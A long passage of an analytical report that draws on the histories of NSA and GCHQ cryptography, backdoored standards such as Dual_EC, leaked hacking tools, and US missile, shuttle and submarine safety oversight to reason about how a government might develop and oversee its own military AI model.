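The NSA took over this work when President Truman created it in 1952, and its contractors had failures too. The NSA's declassified account of its computers describes NOMAD, a contract worth more than $3 million for a machine to sort the 37 tons of intercepts that arrived each month. The machine could not cope with the volume. IBM's HARVEST, which entered service in 1962, cost more and ran slower than planned and was very hard to use, though the agency kept it for 14 years. From the mid-1960s the NSA increasingly bought commercial computers and wrote its own software for them. In 1976 it took delivery of one of the first Cray-1 supercomputers. Senior people also moved between the agency and industry. Howard Engstrom, a founder of Engineering Research Associates, joined the NSA in 1956, became its deputy director and returned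 to industry in 1958.

Britain had a stronger start but got less out of it. Its wartime code-breakers had Colossus, the first large electronic digital computer, working in January 1944. Officials had eight of the ten machines destroyed soon after the war and the last two in the 1960s. They kept the project secret until the 1970s. Americans who had seen Colossus took what they learned into companies that could sell computers openly.

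The NSA could divide the work this way because it began with most of the expertise. As late as 1978, the National Science Foundation regarded it as the only part of the US government with competent cryptologists. A military AI laboratory founded today would not have that advantage.

### A chip plant that fell behind

The NSA also tried making its own hardware. Around 1990 it opened a semiconductor plant at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, to make chips for code machines and other secret equipment. The agency owned the plant and National Semiconductor ran it, much as contractors ran the nuclear laboratories. Making the chips on site protected the designs and prevented tampering in transit.

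But each new generation of chips needs new and more expensive equipment. A commercial manufacturer can spread that cost over millions of customers, while the NSA's plant had a single customer with small orders. By the early 2000s the plant was well behind the industry, and in 2004 the Pentagon and the NSA turned to IBM, which agreed to make sensitive chips in American plants with vetted staff. In 2015 IBM left the business and handed its plants to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to Abu Dhabi's government. The Pentagon then had to negotiate new security arrangements with a supplier it had not chosen.

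The NSA's chip plant stayed useful after it fell behind because a ten-year-old chip can still encrypt a radio message. A government AI model that fell behind would lose its value much sooner.

### Public-key cryptography, found and shelved

GCHQ's best-known discovery grew out of the problem of distributing secret keys. In the 1960s, anyone who wanted to send a secret message first had to give the recipient a key, and armed forces had to print, guard and deliver enormous quantities of them. James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, assumed like everyone else that sharing a key beforehand was unavoidable, until he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report. It described a system in which the recipient of a call hides it by adding noise to the line, then subtracts the same noise afterwards. Because the recipient takes part in the encryption, the two sides need not share a secret beforehand. In *The history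 of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls working out one night in bed that written messages could, in theory, have the same protection. He circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970.

Ellis could not find a practical method, and says his number theory was too weak. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson described another in January 1974. Williamson later devised a simpler scheme, which works like this with very small numbers:

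1. Both sides agree openly on a base, 5, and a divisor, 23.
2. One side picks a secret number, 6, works out 5⁶ = 15,625 and divides by 23. It sends the remainder, 8.
3. The other side picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends its remainder, 19.
4. The first side raises 19 to the power 6 and the second raises 8 to the power 15. After dividing by 23, both have a remainder of 2, which they can use as a key.

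An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19 but not the secret numbers. Working out the secret numbers from these is easy because they are so small, but nobody has published a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published essentially Williamson's scheme in 1976. In 1977 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman at MIT described RSA, a more general form of Cocks's method. GCHQ said nothing about its earlier work until December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discoveries independently, according to the press article *Going to War over Prime Numbers*.

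The secret team was therefore about three to seven years ahead, depending on which step one counts, but did very little with its lead. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics without seeing why it mattered. He writes that soldiers get their keys from the chain of command, so military cryptographers had no reason to think about strangers who want to communicate safely. Ellis's account contradicts part of this, because he started from the cost of distributing keys. *Front doors and strong locks*, by the later GCHQ director Hannigan (2016), gives the simpler explanation that computing was too expensive at the time. But Schneier's argument probably holds for digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. They became one of the method's main uses, and Ellis's history never mentions them. Hannigan also concedes that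 the agency was "not instinctively keen to share with academia". It has since become more open, and has even published a failed design for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

### DES: a short key and strong tables

In the United States, outsiders could examine a cipher the NSA had helped shape, but not the reasons for its design. In 1973, the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted one, the NSA tested it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

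Critics complained that the key was only 56 bits long. The NSA had wanted 48 and IBM 64, and they compromised. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many. At a government workshop in 1976, most participants thought a machine costing $10–12 million could try every key in six months to ten years. Critics also objected that IBM, at the NSA's request, would not publish all the design rules for the cipher's eight internal tables, called S-boxes. Some suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the tables.

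The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had its staff investigate. Its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had persuaded IBM "that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. The conclusion was right as far as anyone now knows, but the committee could not publish the evidence, and suspicion persisted for more than a decade.

The secrecy ended because two outsiders found the technique that IBM and the NSA had been hiding. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) presented an attack that broke a version of DES with eight rounds of scrambling in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full 16-round cipher resisted the attack.

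The attack uses pairs of messages that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. DES mixes the key into a message by comparing them bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If the attacker compares two scrambled messages in the same way, the key cancels out. Suppose part of one message is 1010, the same part of the other is 1000, and the key is 0110. The scrambled versions are 1100 and 1110, which differ only in the third bit, as the originals did. The same would be true with any other key. The attacker can then follow the difference through the tables. If a table usually turns one difference into another, the attacker can eventually use that pattern to work out parts of the key.

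Coppersmith (1994), a former member of the IBM team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew of this attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. One of the team's rules was that no input difference to a table could produce any one output difference more than a quarter of the time. If the tables behave independently, a pattern that runs through 20 of them has at most about one chance in 4²⁰, or a trillion, of holding. To break full DES, Biham and Shamir's attack needs the victim's machine to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret because it worked against many other ciphers, including those of foreign governments.

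The secret designers were thus some 16 years ahead of the public on one important attack. They had not foreseen linear cryptanalysis, a different method that the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, which needs fewer messages to break DES. The short key proved the more serious weakness. The Senate committee reported in 1978 that most scientists it consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years, but the government was still endorsing it in the 1990s. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

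### Clipper and Dual_EC

The government kept the whole cipher secret in its next big proposal, the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let police with a warrant listen in. Each chip sent a block of data with the call, and government agencies that held the chip's key could use the block to recover the key for that call. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check.

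The NSA gave a prototype to Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In 1994 he showed that the check was only 16 bits long, so a random fake block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. His computer could find a working fake in about 42 minutes on average. A user could then keep the strong encryption and leave the police with a useless block. Even apart from this flaw, few people wanted to buy Clipper. Its NSA-designed cipher, Skipjack, held up much better. After the agency published it in 1998, outsiders soon broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but not the full one. The agency had done well at cipher design, its traditional specialty, but made an elementary mistake in the wiretapping feature, which was new to it.

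Dual_EC, a random-number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, probably had a deliberate flaw. Computers use such generators to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA supplied the two fixed points on a mathematical curve that Dual_EC used. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points might know a secret number linking them. With that number and about 32 bytes of output, an eavesdropper could predict everything the generator produced next.

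NIST left the standard in place for six more years. In September 2013, news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme costing $250 million a year. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts that the programme aimed, among other things, to "insert vulnerabilities" into commercial systems and to influence standards. The reports gave Dual_EC as an example. NIST withdrew Dual_EC in 2014, and outside reviewers told the institute that it had relied too much on the NSA's expertise. The NSA has never confirmed the backdoor, but most cryptographers are convinced it exists.

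Other people could use the same flaw. Juniper Networks had built Dual_EC, with a point of its own, into firewalls that protected corporate and government networks. In 2012 intruders replaced that point, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper discovered the change only in 2015. A military that secretly built special access into its own model would run a similar risk if someone else learned the trigger.

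### AES and open competition

NIST had already chosen its most successful cipher differently, through an open competition. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to propose a successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 designs, published them with the designers' reasoning and encouraged competitors to attack one another's work. At the first conference, in 1998, rival cryptographers broke Deutsche Telekom's entry while its designers were still presenting it. NIST cut the list to five and in 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

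The NSA advised on the competition and tested the finalists. In 2003 it approved AES, a cipher two foreigners had designed in public, for protecting top-secret information, and AES has been used for that ever since. By then the agency's lead in this field had shrunk. In 1995 it changed one of its own published standards, a hash function called SHA, without explaining why. French researchers worked out the weakness behind the change three years later.

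Publishing a frontier model so that anyone can try to break it would be riskier than publishing a cipher. A good cipher stays secure when an enemy knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret, but an enemy who has a model's weights can use the model. An agency could more easily adopt the AES practice of having rival experts try to break each design before anyone uses it, relying only on experts with security clearances if necessary.

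### The unexplained seeds

The suspicion around Dual_EC spread to older standards that were probably sound. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which are equations that computers use for digital signatures and for agreeing on keys. These curves now protect much of the web. One number in each equation came from running an arbitrary "seed" through a scrambling function, which should prevent anyone from choosing a weak curve directly. But somebody who secretly knew of a rare kind of weak curve could have tried many seeds until one produced it.

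The NSA supplied the seeds and did not say where they came from. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible, later recalled scrambling a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he could not remember the exact words and nobody could find a record. He died in early 2023. In *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, Weis reports asking NIST for documents in 2019 and learning that it had none.

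In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found how the seeds were made. Solinas's team had started an ordinary random-number generator from the computer's clock on several dates in 1997 and 1998 and used its output rather than a joke. Valsorda reproduced the seeds with his own program and paid the reward he had offered three years earlier (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

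The finding limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or 2²⁶. Valsorda allows for a choice among the first 16 usable seeds from each starting time, which gives about 2³⁰, or a billion, possibilities. That would be enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects one in a billion, but not the much rarer kind that critics had in mind. Their most detailed scenario needed 2⁷⁰ tries, a trillion times as many. About half of the generator's usable seeds never appeared in the standard, and nobody yet knows why, but Valsorda's estimate allows generously for this. Cook (2026) calls the curves exonerated in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. That is slightly too strong for a calculation about probability, but a backdoor is now much less plausible.

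It is hard to say how much harm the silence did. Cook writes that suspicion held back adoption of the curves, and Valsorda writes that speculation damaged confidence in sound systems. In 2005 a European group published alternative curves with seeds taken from the digits of π and *e*, so that anyone could see where the seeds came from. Yet Anthropic says most researchers already trusted the NIST curves, and the popular rival Curve25519 had other attractions, such as speed. Some of the NSA's accusers also had competing products. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) describes how supporters of RSA claimed in the 1990s that a rival NSA signature standard had a backdoor. Valsorda now prefers the NIST curves to Curve25519, but new methods that can withstand quantum computers are about to replace both.

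The NSA could have prevented most of this by writing a few lines on how it chose the seeds. Because it explained so little, outsiders could not tell the strong tables in DES or the innocent seeds from the points in Dual_EC. A military that trained its own model would need much fuller records, because nobody could reconstruct a training run from the finished weights the way Claude reconstructed the seeds.

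### Stolen tools

The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, using flaws it collects in common software and programs it writes to exploit them. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing some of those programs. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which could take over a Windows computer through its file-sharing system. Former officials have said the NSA used the flaw for more than five years before warning Microsoft. Microsoft had released a patch in March, a month before the leak, but many organisations had not installed it.

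On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June, Russia's military intelligence service used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

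Nobody has publicly established who took the tools. The investigation uncovered Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken secret files home for about 20 years. Prosecutors said he had up to 50 terabytes of data, but they never charged him with passing it on. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up only 2 terabytes, and the agency with perhaps the most computer security experience in the world had failed to notice a much larger loss. Microsoft could repair the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but no update would disable a stolen model.

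### What outsiders found

The NSA had internal lawyers, inspectors and rules throughout this period, but people outside the agency exposed its most serious abuses. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found that three telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since 1945, in an operation called SHAMROCK. By the end, analysts were reading about 150,000 messages a month. In a second operation, MINARET, the agency searched its intercepts for the names of more than a thousand Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War. Declassified records later showed that Church was on the list. Neither operation had a warrant. The agency's staff treated SHAMROCK as routine for 30 years and sent out the MINARET reports without the agency's name on them.

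Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a court to approve surveillance inside the United States. Its judges sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side. The court could refuse a request, but it depended on the government to describe the technology accurately. In early 2009 Justice Department lawyers noticed that the NSA had misdescribed to the court a system that checked Americans' phone records every day against a list of suspicious numbers. The agency had said that every number on the list met the legal standard, but only 1,935 of 17,835 did. The NSA explained that no single person had understood the whole system, and Judge Reggie Walton temporarily required it to seek the court's approval for each search. A military could easily give the same explanation for a large AI model.

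The public learned of this only after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, which showed that the court had been letting the NSA collect the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls since 2006, based on a secret reading of the law. An internal NSA audit had counted 2,776 breaches of the surveillance rules in a year, but the auditors were checking whether staff followed the rules and had no reason to ask whether the law permitted the phone records programme at all. In 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, concluded that the law did not permit it, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2015. The board also found no terrorism investigation in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. In Britain, a tribunal ruled the same year that GCHQ's use of intercepts from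 the NSA had been unlawful until December 2014 because the public could not know the rules.

Some members of Congress had known about the phone records all along. Ron Wyden, who had criticised the nuclear weapons plants in 1987 and was now on the Senate's intelligence committee, had learned of the programme in classified briefings. In March 2013 he publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from telling the public.

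## Missiles, spacecraft and submarines: contractors build, government checks

The NSA could hire most of the country's code-makers and code-breakers because almost nobody else employed any. But many of the engineers who could build missiles already worked for aircraft and electronics companies, which wanted the work. The armed forces, and later NASA, let these companies do most of the building and concentrated on setting requirements and checking the results. In the 1950s, before this became normal, the Army and the Air Force used opposite methods to develop nearly the same missile.

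### Thor and Jupiter

In November 1955 the Pentagon approved two nuclear missiles, Jupiter and Thor, each with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles. An Army team under the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun designed Jupiter at Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, and built and tested the first missiles itself. The Air Force left Thor's design, construction and testing to contractors. According to Spaceline's *Thor Fact Sheet*, the Army waited for a final design before issuing a production contract, while the Air Force gave one to Douglas Aircraft that December, as soon as it had approved a concept.

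| | Thor (contractors) | Jupiter (in-house) |
|---|---|---|
| First launch attempt | January 1957 | March 1957 |
| First successful long-range flight | September 1957 | May 1957 |
| Flight tests to May 1958 | 14 | 8 |
| Exploded on the launch stand | 4 | 0 |
| Flew for the full planned time | 4 | 4 |
| Usual wait at the launch site | about 4 months | under 1 month |
| First deployment abroad | Britain, 1958 | Italy, 1960 |

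The test record comes from *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960) by GAO, Congress's auditor. Jupiter did better, but the numbers are small. If the two missiles had been equally reliable, Jupiter would still have made at least four of the eight full-length flights about 29% of the time by chance.

GAO's account of why Thor did worse is stronger evidence than the count. The Army clamped every assembled Jupiter to a test stand and ran its engine for about 25 to 30 seconds before sending it to Florida for launch. Air Force policy also called for ground tests, but no complete Thor had a full-length one until May 1958, 16 months after the first launch attempt. Until then, the Air Force relied on firings of 5 to 12.5 seconds on the launch stand. It tried to launch one Thor without this short firing, and the missile exploded during the attempt.

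The Air Force had asked for a "maximum risk" programme. Its evaluators called one bidder's plan, which had more ground firings, "conservative". The Air Force then scheduled the first flight seven months earlier to match schedules that the same evaluators thought too optimistic. The ground-test stand was ten months late, partly because the Air Force and Douglas spent much of 1956 arguing over who should pay for it. The last items in dispute cost $252,530. Von Braun's team already had a stand from earlier missiles.

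The two services also responded differently to a fault in a part that both missiles used. Rocketdyne made the engines for Thor, Jupiter and the larger Atlas, and the turbopumps that fed them fuel were nearly identical. In late 1957 the pumps began to fail in flight. The Army postponed two launches, found the weakness and sent its pumps back to Rocketdyne, which needed about 16 days to modify them. Jupiter's next ten flights had no pump failures. The Air Force kept flying and ordered the main repair only for engines still in production. It lost a Thor in August 1958 and an Atlas in September to pump failures, then recalled the rest. GAO concluded that the Air Force could have repaired both missiles without delaying its tests.

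In-house development helped the Army because its engineers could test without first negotiating a contract. But the Air Force skipped ground tests and flew with suspect pumps because its own officers chose speed, not because it had hired contractors. Thor did enter service before Jupiter, though part of Jupiter's delay was political. In November 1956 the defence secretary gave the Air Force control of all land-based missiles of this range, so the Army was developing a weapon it would not be allowed to use.

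The costs of Jupiter and Thor cannot be fairly compared. The Army estimated early on that Jupiter would cost $452 million, but GAO reported only some of Thor's costs. Douglas had expected to launch 47 Thors by June 1958 for $6.5 million, but by then it had spent $9.6 million on 16. The Air Force also refused to show the auditors its internal progress reviews, claiming privilege rather than military secrecy.

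The Air Force's supporters thought the Army's in-house method had no future. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Missile Hoax* argued that technology flourishes in competitive industry but stagnates in military arsenals, and that Jupiter depended on an engine industry had developed for the Air Force. The article was right about the engine. Other companies supplied Jupiter's guidance and nose cone, and Chrysler took over production, so even the Army's in-house missile was partly built by contractors.

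A Pentagon committee was still choosing between the two missiles when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The defence secretary then put both into production, and neither missile's test record decided what happened to the two organisations. The Army's missile agency closed a few years later. Most of von Braun's team moved to NASA in 1960 and became its Marshall Space Flight Center, which developed the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The Air Force kept its contractors, and Thor became the basis of the Delta family of space rockets.

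### Advisers who could not sell

The Air Force had too few engineers to direct its missile contractors, which eventually numbered more than 30, so in 1954 it hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to do this. The company helped choose the contractors, set technical requirements and reviewed test plans, so it saw the designs and problems of firms it might later compete with. The Air Force barred it from making parts for the missiles it supervised. But Ramo-Wooldridge built space probes, and in 1958 it merged with Thompson Products, a large parts manufacturer. It also moved its advisory work into a subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories, but the parent company still owned it, so rivals were not reassured.

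In 1959 a House committee recommended turning the subsidiary into a non-profit body. The Air Force instead founded a new non-profit, the Aerospace Corporation, in June 1960. Many of the subsidiary's engineers moved there, and the company they left was free to compete for contracts. Aerospace has no shareholders and manufactures nothing, so contractors can show it their designs without helping a competitor. Today it is an FFRDC, and federal rules generally stop such centres from competing with companies for government work.

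Before Aerospace, the Air Force had taken advice from another non-profit, the RAND Corporation, which did research for it. In February 1954 RAND examined the requirements for Atlas, which was then not expected to be ready until after 1965. The Air Force wanted half of the missiles to land within about 1,500 feet of the target. RAND suggested relaxing this to two or three miles, since new warheads would be powerful enough to make up the difference, and estimated that this and other changes would save at least five years. A company hoping to sell the guidance system would have had less reason to propose a looser accuracy requirement. But RAND and Aerospace both depended on the Air Force for most of their income, so they were more independent of its suppliers than of the Air Force itself.

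The government also needed its own people who could tell good advice from bad, because officials who could not assess a design themselves would in practice be leaving the decision to the company selling it. In April 1962 a committee under President Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, reported on this problem. According to *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (Lofgren, 2021), the Bell Report recommended that the government keep relying heavily on contractors but retain enough skill in-house to manage and judge their work.

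The government was losing such people because industry paid more. A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962), which advises the Pentagon, mostly agreed with the Bell Report's findings. In a letter to Congress about the report, Kennedy (1962) asked for federal salaries comparable to private ones, and Congress accepted that principle in October. But the pay gap came back, and it is now much wider for AI researchers than it was for rocket engineers.

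### Challenger

Marshall had the skilled staff that the Bell Report called for. It supervised Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters in Utah. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints between each booster's sections. In 1978 and 1979 Marshall's engineers wrote memos calling the joint design unacceptable. After seals burned badly on a flight in 1985, Marshall's booster manager placed a formal restriction on further launches and then waived it for flight after flight.

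On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures below freezing, and the engineers did not want to fly with the joints colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight, because cold rubber seals poorly. Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation and pointed out that the data did not prove the danger. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and reversed the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

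The presidential commission that investigated found that nobody had invited a safety officer to the discussion, and that the officials who gave final approval never learned of the discussion. Marshall's safety staff worked under the managers whose hardware they were supposed to check. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

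NASA owned the shuttle and employed people who understood the fault. Those people could not stop the launch, and the managers who could were also responsible for keeping to the schedule. Thiokol's engineers were in much the same position at their company.

### Columbia and the call for a technical authority

NASA reorganised its safety offices after Challenger, but the old pressures returned. In 1996 it handed most of the shuttle's daily work to a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin and cut the number of its own staff who inspected that work. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem because those shuttles had all returned safely.

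Engineers asked for military photographs of the wing, but mission managers cancelled the request. Boeing's analysts estimated the damage with a computer model based on tests with much smaller pieces. They concluded that the wing was probably safe, and the managers accepted this without asking much about the uncertainty. On 1 February hot gas entered through a hole in the wing, and Columbia broke up over Texas with seven people aboard.

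The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August and blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. Before both accidents, engineers had to prove that a flight was dangerous, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority, an office that could refuse approval on safety grounds and was independent of the programme's schedule and budget. It would set the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as a fault needing investigation, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly. Under such a system, Marshall's booster manager could not have waived the restriction that applied to Challenger's flight.

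### Naval Reactors

The board praised two Navy programmes as models. One was Naval Reactors, an office of both the Navy and the Energy Department. Admiral Hyman Rickover built it from the late 1940s to put nuclear reactors in submarines, and led it until 1982. Contractors run its laboratories and make the reactors, but the office approves their designs in detail, selects and trains the crews, and keeps its own representatives at laboratories and shipyards. The director now serves for eight years, long enough to have to deal with the results of earlier decisions.

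After the Columbia accident, Admiral Frank Bowman, then the office's director, described its safety culture to a House committee (*2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, 2003). By then, the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board particularly liked the office's habit of asking for dissenting views and looking for them when nobody offered any.

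Naval Reactors both develops the Navy's reactors and enforces their safety rules, so independence doesn't explain its good safety record. The nuclear weapons plants had a similar arrangement with far worse results. Naval Reactors probably did better because it has had stable, technically expert leadership and does not command the ships, so it has less reason to put their schedules first. Civilian reactor experts also review its new designs.

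The system depended heavily on Rickover. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian nuclear agency and had strong support in Congress, which made it hard for other admirals to overrule him. But in 1985 the Navy secretary censured him for accepting gifts over many years from General Dynamics, a submarine builder he was supposed to oversee. Rickover had also fought the company bitterly over its bills, so it is unclear whether the gifts influenced him.

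### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

The second model began with the loss of USS Thresher, a submarine built by the Navy's own Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine. The yard had just finished overhauling the submarine when it sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963. All 129 people aboard died, 112 of them Navy personnel and 17 civilians (Eccles 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*).

Investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and the flooding had shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the system that should have raised the submarine by blowing water out of its ballast tanks. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During the overhaul, the yard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. At that rate, Thresher would have gone to sea with about 400 substandard joints.

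The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a certification programme with a narrow purpose. It aims to keep water out of the hull and to make sure that a crew can bring a flooding submarine to the surface. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, explained the programme to the same House committee that heard Bowman. His office set SUBSAFE's technical requirements. Certification works roughly as follows:

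1. Engineers mark on the submarine's plans every part that must hold back the sea or help the crew recover from flooding. The strict rules apply only inside this boundary.
2. The technical authority sets requirements for the design, materials, workmanship and testing of those parts.
3. The shipyard records how it met each requirement. It must trace critical metal parts to their test results and keep signed records of welds, inspections and pressure tests. An experienced worker's opinion that a joint looks sound does not count.
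4. If a part falls short, the yard must fix it or ask the technical authority to accept the departure. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, may choose only among options that the authority has approved.
5. Before sea trials, auditors who did not do the work inspect the submarine and check samples of its records. The yard must resolve the problems they find.
6. The submarine may go on trials, including a dive to its maximum permitted depth, only when the programme manager, the technical authority and the safety office all agree. If it passes, the Navy certifies it for unrestricted operations.
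7. Anyone who later opens a certified system must record what they disturbed, and the yard must test and certify it again. Crews and yards also carry out regular inspections, and a submarine that misses them can lose permission to dive to full depth.

The Navy collected the requirements in a manual in 1974, after a decade of further research, according to Naval Sea Systems Command. Auditors also visit shipyards between certifications to check whether the yards' methods still work. The programme's leaders see complacency as a constant danger, and every year they remind staff how Thresher sank.

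In SUBSAFE's first 50 years, the Navy did not lose a single submarine certified under the programme, according to Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired its oversight committee. Between 1915 and 1963 it had lost 16 submarines outside combat. USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, but the Navy had postponed some of its safety work and never fully certified it. Better navigation and sturdier designs must explain part of the improvement, since many of the early losses were collisions or involved primitive boats. The 2005 crash of USS San Francisco is more direct evidence that the programme helped. The submarine hit an underwater mountain at high speed, which killed one sailor and crushed its bow, but it still surfaced and sailed to port.

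The programme's weak point is that it relies on honest records. For more than 30 years, a laboratory director at the Bradken foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls, affecting about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy. Auditors missed the fraud, and a colleague discovered it only in 2017, after noticing altered test cards. The Navy then had to spend millions of dollars checking its submarines.

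SUBSAFE applies the same rules in government and private yards, and a government yard built Thresher, so ownership does not explain the improvement in safety. A better explanation is that SUBSAFE separates safety decisions from cost and schedule and demands physical evidence. The technical authority is independent of the programme manager, but everyone who makes those decisions still works for the Navy, which wants the submarine.

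### Commercial Crew

NASA later gave up owning the spacecraft as well. After the shuttle retired in 2011, its Commercial Crew programme paid companies to fly astronauts to the International Space Station in capsules the companies would own. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, SpaceX's Crew Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, while Boeing's Starliner still lacked certification to carry crews. SpaceX had clearly delivered what NASA paid for, although 12 flights are too few to show that Dragon is safer than the shuttle, which flew 24 times before the Challenger accident.

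Starliner's first uncrewed test flight, in December 2019, reached the wrong orbit because its clock was wrong. A joint team from NASA and Boeing found two coding errors, and NASA said the review also exposed organisational problems in Boeing's work. In 2021, 13 of 24 valves in the propulsion system stuck shut before launch. A second test flight in 2022 reached the station, although three thrusters failed.

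NASA put two astronauts on the next flight, in June 2024. As Starliner approached the station, more thrusters failed and the crew briefly lost full control of the capsule before regaining it and docking. NASA brought Starliner home empty. The astronauts, who had expected to be away for 8 to 14 days, returned in a Dragon in March 2025.

In February 2026, NASA published the findings of an independent investigation, which made 61 recommendations, and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), the investigators found that NASA had supervised Boeing with a "limited-touch" approach and did not know enough about the capsule to certify it. Boeing's propulsion system had been operating outside the limits of its qualification tests. Earlier inquiries had often stopped at the immediate cause of a fault or accepted the fault as unexplained,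 and sometimes they got even the immediate cause wrong.

NASA's wish to have two working suppliers also distorted its judgement. Witnesses said it was widely believed that managers in the Commercial Crew programme could succeed only if Starliner launched. After the flight, that programme first investigated itself and did not declare a mishap, although the cost was about a hundred times the threshold for the most serious category. NASA took 21 months to classify it correctly, according to the inspector general. Scientific American reported that people outside Boeing and the programme had felt shut out of discussions during the mission, and that some of them said astronaut safety was less central than it should have been.

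The investigators finished their report in November 2025, before Jared Isaacman, who released the findings, became NASA's administrator. He had already flown to orbit twice with SpaceX, so Boeing's supporters might doubt his neutrality, but he put much of the blame on NASA.

Private ownership does not explain Starliner's failures, because SpaceX also owned its capsule, had the same customer and worked under the same kind of contract. SpaceX had an advantage because it had flown a cargo version of Dragon since 2012. In April 2019, a Crew Dragon exploded during a ground test with nobody aboard, and SpaceX fixed the fault before flying astronauts.

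NASA also checked Boeing and SpaceX differently. The inspector general found that officials were overconfident in Boeing because of its long experience in space, accepted unrealistic schedules and did not use their limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator. Steve Stich, NASA's programme manager, had conceded in 2020 that staff spent more time on SpaceX's unfamiliar methods than on Boeing's traditional ones. By then NASA had technical authorities of the kind the Columbia board wanted, but they could not judge a design properly when the agency had not obtained enough information about it.

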